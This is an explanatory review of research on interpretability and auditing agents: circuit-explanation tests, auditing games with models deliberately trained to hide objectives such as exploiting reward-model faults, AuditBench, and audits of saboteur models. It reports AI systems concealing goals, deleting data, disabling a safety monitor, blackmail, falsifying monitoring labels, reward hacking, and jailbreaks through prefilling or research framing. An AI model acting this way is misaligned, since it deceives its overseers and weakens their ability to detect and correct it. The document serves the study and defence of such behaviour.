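A system can also do well without having seen the paper. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 several times about the entity-tracking circuit, using a prompt that listed seven boxes and their contents and ended "Box Z contains the". Each time, Claude said it didn't recognise the circuit. It then reasoned that some heads would have to link each object to its box, others would have to find the box named at the end of the prompt, and late heads would have to attend back to the right object and copy it. This broadly matches the published explanation.

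Claude's guess about where these heads are was much worse. It placed the final step in layers 8 to 11, which would suit a 12-layer model such as GPT-2 Small, but in LLaMA-7B the heads that fetch the object are in layers 14 to 29. The replication test gives the agent the locations, however, so it needs only to supply the heads' functions, which it can guess. Once it knows that a head is late in the model and acts on the last word, "copies the answer" is a good guess.

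An agent can more easily match a published explanation without reading the circuit because few circuits have been studied well. Most of these circuits handle short, artificial sentences with an obvious solution, and the same few roles recur, such as copying a word or detecting a repetition. A useful control would be to have a language model predict each attention head's role from only the task and the head's location, then count only the agent's improvement over that score.

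### Adding noise to the evidence

To find out whether the systems used their evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted it. On the GPT-2 Small indirect-object task, they shuffled each tool's results at random and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the system receives the real evidence, and at α = 1 it receives only shuffled numbers. The shuffling covered attention weights, logit-lens probabilities, and the changes in probability from activation patching. The researchers ran both the agent and the single-prompt system three times at each of seven values of α. If a system were reciting the paper, its score should stay high however noisy the evidence became.

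Component functionality accuracy changed little at low noise levels and fell sharply only when α was above 0.7. The fall shows that the systems don't rely on memory alone. But accuracy may have held steady at lower noise levels either because memory made up for the damaged evidence or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

The second explanation is plausible. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.81 on "Joseph", the recipient, and shuffling moves this value to "store". Ignoring the small weights on other words, at α = 0.6 "Joseph" gets 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.32 and "store" gets 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49, so the false peak is higher. But if each result is shuffled separately, the false peak lands on a different word in the next sentence, while the real one is always on the recipient. A reader with ten sentences can still find the pattern. At α = 0.9 the real peak is only 0.08 and is easy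 to miss.

Knowing what to expect also helps a reader choose between two peaks, so a reader can use both expectation and evidence. The sharp fall in score doesn't rule out memory either, because a model might need a recognisable pattern to recall the published circuit. Heavy noise would then lower its score even though the answer came from memory.

Renumbering the heads within each layer would be a more direct test. It leaves the model's outputs unchanged but makes a memorised list of heads wrong. If a system still called head 9 in layer 9 a name mover, that would show it was relying on the memorised list.

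### Scoring without a human answer

Haklay and colleagues' proposed remedy avoids published explanations altogether. It rests on swap-invariance: if two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They test the two halves of a head separately. The KQ weights determine which tokens the head attends to, and the OV weights determine what it writes after attending to them. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

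dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

Each JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the swap. It is 0 if the swap doesn't change them and grows as the difference between them increases. The researchers measured it for every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 examples.

They then gave each grouping a silhouette score. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 would score 0.5. A head's score is negative if it is closer on average to another group than to its own.

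| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean (best) | Single prompt, mean (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

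Both systems grouped heads better than chance but, on average, usually worse than the human experts. The measure also tends to agree with the replication test. On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores matched the published groups more closely, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74, but on Pythia-160M the correlation was only 0.03. Scores varied widely between runs, so the measure could help choose the best of several runs when the right answer is unknown.

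The published human groupings score far below the maximum of 1, and almost 0 on coloured objects. On acronyms, each system's best run scored 0.30, against 0.16 for the human grouping. The systems may have found a better grouping, but with only eight heads the difference could also be luck.

The remedy fixes only part of the problem, because the silhouette score depends on how the heads are grouped and not on what the system wrote about them. A group of name movers labelled "punctuation detectors" would score as well as one with the right label. A system that remembered the published groups would get the same score as those groups, 0.21, without running an experiment. The method covers attention heads but not MLP layers, and it doesn't assess how the system reached its conclusions. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

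Swapping may also measure something other than shared function. Exchanging two heads that barely affect the output changes little, so they look alike even if they do different things. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared exchanging two whole layers with copying one over the other. In Qwen3-8B, the two tests identified different layers as redundant, and removing the layers chosen by copying did 2.6 to 5.1 times as much damage as removing those chosen by exchange. In Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of test made little difference to the damage. Depth may also matter. In GPT-2 Medium, the two layers in each of the ten most interchangeable pairs were at most three layers apart. Heads in a published group are often at similar depths, so the silhouette score may partly reward grouping heads by layer. Garcia's results are about layers, and nobody has yet shown how far they apply to single heads.

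Another score that needs no human explanation is faithfulness, which measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's output when researchers replace the signals from everything outside it. It tests which components were chosen, not the account of what they do, and it can be higher for the worse of two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that four automated methods had found in language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched the model's answers less often on new prompts. The paper attributes this partly to the replaced signals, which give the remaining components unusual inputs. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases. The paper's test on new prompts also replaces outside signals, so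 it isn't a perfect reference either.

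## Can agents find behaviours that were deliberately hidden in a model?

Researchers can also train a whole language model to misbehave in a particular way and not to admit it, so that they know the right answer in advance. In an auditing game, one group trains such a model, and a second group, which knows nothing about the training, has to work out what is wrong with it.

People and agents looking for hidden behaviours mostly read conversations with the model, its training data and lists of its active features, and seldom read whole attribution graphs. Among the systems described so far, only Circuit Oracle uses graphs for a task like this, when it gets a model to reveal a secret word. Auditors look for what a model tends to do and why, so a high score at finding hidden behaviours wouldn't show that an agent could trace the steps behind a single output.

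### A model that exploits its graders

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), ran the game that later work has reused most. It concerns reward models. Companies train chat models partly on scores from a reward model, a network that imitates human judgements of answers. If the reward model has systematic faults, the chat model may learn to exploit them even when users would object. Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku this objective, in four steps:

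1. They invented 52 faults. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes that contain chocolate, and mark down answers that advise seeing a doctor.
2. They had a language model write documents describing these faults, such as paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, many of which cited a fictional Oxford study. They then continued Haiku's pretraining on them.
3. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the faults and held back the other five.
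4. They trained it to conceal the objective, partly by including adversarial questions designed to expose it.

The model also exploited the five faults held back from training, and it picked up new ones at run time. In one test, it read several news articles, one of which claimed that reward models rate code blocks highly, and then put an unnecessary code block in an answer about solar panels. A model that had only memorised 47 habits wouldn't do this, so Marks and colleagues had good grounds for saying they knew the model's objective.

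### Four human teams

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. They had about a day to explore, then up to two days to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself. This was one of the five held-back faults, so the fine-tuning data contained no examples of it. A winning report had to attribute the habit to known faults in reward models and list more than 90% of the 52 faults.

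Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. About 450 of the sample's 4.5 million pretraining sequences were planted documents. The fourth team could only send messages to the model. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the fictional faults.

| Team | Access | Elapsed hours worked | Total researcher-hours | How it found the answer |
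|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 | A feature about reward-model bias |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 | Odd behaviours first, then the same kind of feature |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Clues in the model's replies, then a keyword search |
| 4 | Messages only | 14+ | 70+ | Did not find it |

Team 1's researcher looked at which features were active while the model read sentences about AI systems with "potentially concerning behaviors", a phrase adapted from the game's instructions. The second of these sentences activated a feature about reward-model bias, and the passages associated with that feature led directly to the planted documents. The 90 minutes make the team look faster than it was, because the organisers had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders and split it only after this researcher,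 working in New York, had solved the game before most of the Californian members were awake.

Team 3 used assistant prefill, which means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. The opening words described a hidden scratchpad and things the model should remember not to mention. Among hundreds of continuations, the team noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study. By luck, the same invented name, Carlos Mendoza, appeared in both the reinforcement-learning data and a planted document, which helped the team reach the documents slightly sooner.

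Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It came close at times, as when the model, asked to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, gave an average of 8.5. But without the training data, the team couldn't rule out the simple explanation that someone had trained each habit into the model directly. A team could win using only messages to the model, since it would describe all 52 faults to anyone who asked about the Oxford study by name.

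All three successful teams won by finding text that stated the answer. Marks and colleagues later showed that a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, would have led to the same documents as Team 1's feature, though sparse autoencoders did better than such a search on some other queries. The result is therefore more informative about searching training data than about reading a model's internals.

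### An agent plays the same game

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) describes an investigator agent that played this game. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its features. It won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. The rate rose to 42% when many agents investigated in parallel and an outer loop pooled their findings.

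Pooling was meant to counter the agent's tendency to fixate on early hypotheses, but extra attempts alone could produce a gain of this size. If each run has a 13% chance of success, at least one of four independent runs will succeed 43% of the time. The outer loop would still have to identify the correct run, which is hard when the runs disagree and there is no known answer to check them against.

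Feature tools and semantic search were the key to winning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that the 2025 agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the planted documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The successful autoencoder may have worked as a search engine for the planted documents, much as one did for Team 1.

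The agent also had an easier standard to meet than the human teams. According to *When AI Snitches*, an account of the work by the software vendor Maxim, a run counted as a success if the agent discovered that the model knew about the reward-model faults. The human teams had to list the faults as well.

The log of one winning run, which Anthropic released, shows how much such a mark can leave out. After about 30 turns the agent suspected a commercial bias that came from reward-model training. At turn 126 it searched the training data, found the Oxford study, and soon had the right explanation. It then continued for another 650 turns. Late in the run it noticed the same habits in conversations about beekeeping and sewing, decided that no study of reward models could account for them, and widened its theory to coordinated fabrication "across virtually all areas of human knowledge". A simpler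 explanation is that the model has habits, such as adding atomic numbers, that appear whatever the topic. The final report listed 139 behaviours, so at least 87 of the entries were repeats, side effects or mistakes.

Several other things limit the comparison between the human and agent scores. All three teams with data access succeeded, but three is a tiny sample, and each team's composition was different. Anthropic used the game to develop the agent as well as to test it, which could have raised the agent's score, although Anthropic took steps to avoid overfitting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the 2025 grader gave too little credit to reports whose evidence came from the model's internals instead of its training data, which could have lowered the score. Anthropic calls the agents imperfect stand-ins for human auditors because they sometimes struggle where a person wouldn't,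 for example in keeping track of a long investigation. The comparison supports only the rough conclusion that in mid-2025 a single run of the agent was much less reliable than a team of experts with similar access.

### The same model, a newer agent

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again in 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. They chose this model because it had no knowledge of the original paper. They also repaired the grader and adjusted it until its scores agreed with two authors' scores on 22 reports.

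The main addition was a natural language autoencoder, in which one language model turns an activation into a short description and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Agents with this tool could find the root cause without access to training data, while Team 4 had failed without it. Typically, the agent used prompts to bring out an odd habit in the model, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the activations in the reply. Some descriptions labelled the habit as a known reward-model bias.

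The autoencoder's training text contained none of the planted documents, but its two halves began as copies of the model under investigation, which had trained on them. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text didn't reliably help. It had features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

Agents also did better when they could search only the pretraining text than when they could search the fine-tuning data as well. With only the pretraining text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. When they had both, they mostly searched the fine-tuning data, apparently because they expected misbehaviour to start there. That assumption is usually sensible, but it misled them in this game.

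### Fifty-six models instead of one

A score on one model may reflect that model's quirks, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that plays a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in almost every conversation. Others depend on context, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

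For each behaviour, the researchers made four models by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it. They planted it by fine-tuning a model on either 6,000 chats, half of which showed the behaviour, or 40,000 documents that described it. To hide it, they collected the prompts that got a model to confess and rewrote the confessions as innocent replies. In the milder version, they trained the model on these replies. The stronger version, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say.

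In a March 2026 post on the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this second stage and about 2% after KTO. For models trained on chats, the rate fell from about 9% to about 1%.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat normally with the model it was investigating, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration. The test was lenient because only one of the ten guesses had to be right.

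| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with an auxiliary model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling, with an auxiliary model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with an auxiliary model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, a separate auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

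The top three techniques all take the model out of its usual role. In text completion, it continues raw text without chat formatting. In user-turn sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Prefilling works as it did for Team 3. None of them helped the agent when it had to write the prompts itself. They became the best tools in the benchmark once an auxiliary model, given at most a hint by the agent, wrote a varied batch of prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

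The model that flatters Anthropic's staff behaves normally with everyone else, so ordinary questions rarely expose the flattery. User-turn sampling has the model write users' messages. When this model did so, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training chats contained many such users. The agent then tested how the model treated employees of different AI companies. With user-turn sampling, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and in 14 of 16 on a model trained on chats.

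### When tools that work don't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also assessed tools without an agent, by checking whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Several tools that passed this test didn't raise the agent's success rate. The researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

**Agents underuse good tools.** In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When it could prefill the model's response, it often supplied opening words the model would probably have chosen anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling. The auxiliary model closes much of this gap by removing the agent's choice.

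**Noisy tools distract agents.** Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped with one behaviour, giving in to users who are wrong, which the agent found in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Steering a model towards honesty was worse, because the steered model admitted to faults it didn't have and the agent investigated them.

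Agents sometimes had relevant evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. One planted behaviour was to write code that passes tests by hard-coding the answers. For that model, the sparse autoencoder returned a feature for the input and output formats of programming-contest problems, which is nearly the right place to look, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Similarly, when Petri's summaries described a model that grew peppier as a conversation went on, agents reported it as sycophancy.

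The last explanation matters most for attribution graphs, because graph readers also start from labelled features and have to guess what connects them. A more capable agent might use its tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. Their main results come from one small investigator model, Haiku 4.5, so we can't tell which weaknesses are specific to that model and which are common to agents in general.

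White-box tools helped, but consistently less than the best black-box tools. One model expressed scepticism about particular AI laws. On the version trained on documents with the milder hiding, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With either text completion or prefilling with the auxiliary model, neither of which uses the model's internals, it found the behaviour in 15.

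### The way a behaviour was planted

The training method affected the results as much as the tool did. Averaged across all configurations, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder form of hiding, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on chats with KTO. On the KTO group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

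The five white-box tools followed the same pattern. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, made almost no difference on chat-trained models with the milder hiding, and lowered it by more than three points on both kinds of KTO model. Text completion with the auxiliary model reached 86.6% on the easiest group and 82.6% on document-trained models with KTO. This makes sense, since a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour tends to write similar ones when it has no chat format to follow.

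The original game had the same weakness, since the answer was written in the training data. *AuditBench* acknowledges the related problem that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while misbehaviour that arises from many diffuse influences might leave no such trace.

Newer methods show the same division. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the original. One method, weight truncation, keeps only the dominant direction of the change in the weights. Another amplifies tokens that the fine-tuned model favours more than the original does, even if they are too unlikely to appear in normal output. Weight truncation clearly beat earlier methods on models trained on documents but was near the baseline on models trained on chats. The token method performed about the same.

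An auditor may also miss a behaviour because training instilled it only weakly. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested seven of the smaller Qwen3-14B models that accompany the benchmark, chosen for how clearly each showed its hidden behaviour compared with the original Qwen3-14B. Sheshadri and colleagues had confirmed that all 56 Llama models showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama, so this is mainly a concern for the Qwen models.

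Kane and colleagues tested those seven differently, by fine-tuning each model on 200 examples of a related behaviour while letting only a small share of its trainable parameters change. For the model that is sceptical of AI laws, the examples argued for releasing powerful AI quickly and dismissed safety checks. A model that already has a hidden tendency towards the behaviour should learn it more easily than one that doesn't. When 10–20% of the parameters could change, all seven models picked up the behaviour more strongly than the original Qwen3-14B. When all the parameters could change, the difference shrank, because any model can learn 200 examples if enough of its parameters can change.

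The test doesn't require the prompt that triggers the behaviour, which is often the hardest thing to find. But the auditor must already suspect the right topic, so the test helps with only the last part of an investigation. Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Saboteurs that don't hide

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a game closer to the audits that Anthropic does before releasing a model. They fine-tuned a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three models that sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor they were supposed to repair. They also included two harmless models, and they did not train the saboteurs to conceal anything.

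Petri ran about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. A human researcher then had two hours with the results and identified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence about each of the three saboteurs. The automated report and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs.

The agent had found the evidence for the other two. It flagged the sabotage in nearly all its summaries of individual conversations, and some conversations contained explicit statements of intent. But it left this evidence out of its overall report, and the average scores hardly moved, possibly because all five models also misbehaved in scattered, unrelated ways. The researcher succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The automated scores would have been enough if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5. Their misbehaviour made the test unusually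 hard in one respect, though the blatant sabotage made it easy in another.

### What agents find in released models

Released models come with no complete list of hidden behaviours, so researchers can confirm a behaviour that an agent finds, but can't be sure a model has none when the agent finds nothing. According to Maxim, the 2025 investigator found that it could get harmful answers from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 by prefilling the reply or by presenting the request as research, professional training or fiction. It also used a feature related to misinformation to get Opus 4 to write fake news articles that the model would otherwise have refused to write. It missed subtler behaviours that Anthropic documented for the Claude 4 models, including blackmail and acting beyond their instructions.

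A separate Anthropic agent, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, was better at searching broadly. It found seven of ten planted test behaviours and, in Claude 4, the "spiritual bliss" state, an odd pattern described in Anthropic's published assessment of the models. People had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders helped people trace unprompted replies in Russian and other languages to faulty training data.

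Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, available by July 2026, describes cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor other AI systems. Anthropic warns against ranking the models by how often this happened, because a low rate may only mean that the auditors didn't find the version of the scenario that would trigger it.

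A model may also behave differently if it detects a test, and audit conversations are often easy to recognise. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how well Petri's coding transcripts pass for real use. On audits for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task), the transcripts' realism score averaged 4.6%. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the average to 32.8%, and the models cheated about as often as before.

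## Do tools that read a model's internals make an agent's conclusions better?

An agent with access to a model's internals can reach the right conclusion from the conversation alone, because a strong language model can often guess from a conversation why another model did something odd. The value of a tool is therefore its uplift, which is how much better the agent does with the tool than without it. If an agent judges 80% of cases correctly both with a feature tool and from the transcript alone, the tool's uplift is zero.

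The audits of models with planted behaviours measured uplift. Sheshadri and colleagues found that white-box tools gave their agent some uplift, but less than the best black-box tools did. Planted behaviours may be unusually easy for white-box tools. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) measured uplift on behaviours that nobody had planted.

### Explaining odd behaviour by editing the prompt

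Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for strange behaviour in ordinary models and tests what causes it. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour, provided it occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, which another model later uses to count how often it occurs.
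3. **Investigate.** An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects a new batch of answers and measures how much the rate of the behaviour changes.
4. **Verify.** A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The pipeline discards investigations with low scores.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. The mistake appeared in one of 30 answers when the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, and in about 57% when they were named `upper` and `lower`. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference,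 so the surrounding code was not the cause. The agent concluded that Gemma relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

An investigation like this costs about $1.90. Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results of the edits, which anyone can check by rerunning them. They don't treat the written explanations as correct, since many probably leave out a cause or get one partly wrong.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

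Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into a test for other agents. Each question contains the transcript, the odd behaviour, one proposed edit, and the claim that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false if by 15 or less. The false claims are hard to spot because the investigating agent had thought each of those edits worth trying. After filtering out vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that didn't repeat, the researchers had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

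The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, gives the probability that each claim is true. One version sees only the transcript. The others can also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations:

- With the activation oracle, the predictor chooses a stretch of the transcript and asks a question about the activations there.
- With the natural language autoencoder, it chooses up to 32 tokens per call and gets a written description of the activation at each.
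- With the sparse autoencoder, it also chooses up to 32 tokens per call, and gets the 15 most active features at each with their machine-written labels.

The researchers barred the predictor from changing the prompt or the activations, because an agent that could change them would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result. This restriction rules out steering and activation patching, which agents that explain circuits depend on.

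The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
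| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool beat reading the transcript alone, and two of them made Gemini perform clearly worse. When the researchers varied the number of calls and tokens for Opus, the difference from the transcript-only score stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. They also had another model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool. For short transcripts, they gave the predictor every description at once, in case it had been choosing the wrong tokens. None of these changes produced any improvement, and neither did testing a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

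The null result seems unlikely to mean that the transcript already contains everything anyone could use. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict the effect of edits on their own behaviour. On the unfiltered claims, the two models scored 0.015 and 0.033 higher than Opus did from the transcript, so a small improvement was possible that the tools didn't provide. The training doesn't seem to have taught Qwen3-8B to use its own internals, though, because a Llama model trained on the same data predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well.

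### Why the tools gave no uplift

The outputs nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever a link between them. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge read the natural language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour. The judge found a statement that one caused the other for only three of the claims (0.6%). Weaker hints of a link appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

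The predictor did use the tool's output. For example, Gemma had wrongly explained the code snippet `*&a5` as a trick to stop a compiler from optimising. The predictor first attributed the mistake to the unusual code around the snippet. But every description of Gemma's activations repeated the phrase about compilers, and none mentioned the surrounding code. The predictor then correctly answered that Gemma would make the same mistake with the snippet alone.

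In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", the channel of a famous streamer. Gemma had copied the name from the default value for a different tool, the only place it appeared in the prompt. The predictor worked this out without the autoencoder, but when it had the autoencoder, it read descriptions about famous streamers and wrongly decided that changing the default would make no difference.

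Descriptions from this autoencoder pushed Opus towards "no effect" in more than four-fifths of the answers they changed. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one. When a tool often finds nothing relevant, an agent may conclude that there is no effect.

Planted behaviours differ from ordinary mistakes because fine-tuning leaves something out of place in the activations, and an agent only has to look for it. For instance, a model trained to keep a secret word may have that word active when nothing in the conversation refers to it. An ordinary mistake usually comes from something already visible in the prompt, so the agent has to work out which part was responsible. This difference would explain why the same kinds of tool did better in auditing games.

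Some researchers argue that the tools are most useful for suggesting ideas that people then test. Karvonen and colleagues tested this argument on four case studies by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including one in which a model replied in Russian to English prompts because of faulty training data. They described each odd behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for the five most likely causes. In every case, the cause that the autoencoder had pointed to was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which might have influenced the wording. An auditor would also still have to work out which guess is right. That seems to be harder than coming up with plausible causes, and the tools didn't help with it.

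### What a model "knew"

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic reports experimenting with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Some recent cards use readings from such tools to describe a model's state of mind. In a summary of their work published on 21 August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues quote two examples, "the model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior" and "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Three of the four authors work at Anthropic, so they are commenting on their own company's practice.

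A statement like the second makes two claims. One is that something like "this is legitimate" was present in the activations when the researchers read them. The other, which the card doesn't state, is that the model would not have bypassed the permissions if it had thought doing so was illegitimate. The statement is reassuring only if this unstated claim is true, and CHIVE found no uplift for claims of that kind. A direct test would be to tell the model in the prompt that the bypass is forbidden and see whether it still bypasses the permissions, although it is often hard to edit a prompt so that only the suspected cause changes.

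Timing is also a problem because researchers often take these readings after the model has acted, and a representation of a past deception can differ greatly from an intention to deceive. More broadly, interpreting activations has long required caution. Between about 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to catalogue a great deal of information in model activations, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that deciding what its presence shows still takes care.

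The result may also not apply directly to system cards. Most of the behaviours CHIVE found are fairly simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story, while a system card may deal with a model that writes code to fool a grader. More sophisticated behaviour may have clearer representations inside the model. Auditors also tend to follow up unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may carry more information than average ones.

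Anyone who can sample from the model can answer every CHIVE question by running the edit, so in practice these questions don't require an interpretability tool. The tools matter most when no such check exists, for example when auditors suspect that a model recognised a test but didn't mention it. A tool that fails on easy, checkable questions may still work in those cases, but the failure gives no reason to trust it there.

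Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence. They also point out that most case studies in system cards have no transcript-only comparison, so readers can't tell how much the tool added. For example, if a model left a comment in its code about hiding files, a reader could conclude that it "knew" without looking at any activations. Adding the comparison would take little extra work, because it needs only one more agent that reads the same transcript.

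The tools in system cards aren't always the ones CHIVE tested. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an overview of Anthropic's methods for inspecting Claude Mythos Preview, researchers used gradient attributions to find the causally important features, which had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". CHIVE's sparse autoencoder tool showed only which features were active, not how much each one contributed to the output.

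### Agents that read the graph

Attribution graphs consist of such estimates, and Tan and colleagues give the most favourable evidence so far that agents can use them. They presented Circuit Oracle at two workshops of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Circuit Oracle matched or beat specialised methods that don't use the graph on all three test tasks, including getting past a model's refusals.

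The spurious-feature task resembles one from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), where a person reviews the features behind a classifier's decisions and removes those they judge irrelevant to the intended task. The classifier there was meant to identify people's professions from short biographies, but it had learned to rely on gender. Circuit Oracle has agents do the judging, and they trace a probe's decision back through the graph to the features that drive it.

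A much simpler method, which doesn't require reading a circuit, also works on the biographies. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a forum post about the 2024 technique, describes deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the text before training the probe. The resulting probe was 93.7% accurate overall and 89.2% accurate on its worst group. Deleting words only helps people who already suspect that the probe relies on gender, whereas a circuit might reveal a cue nobody had thought of. But a language model that read a few dozen of the biographies could probably think of gender too, so the graph's value depends on how often it reveals a cue that such a reader would miss.

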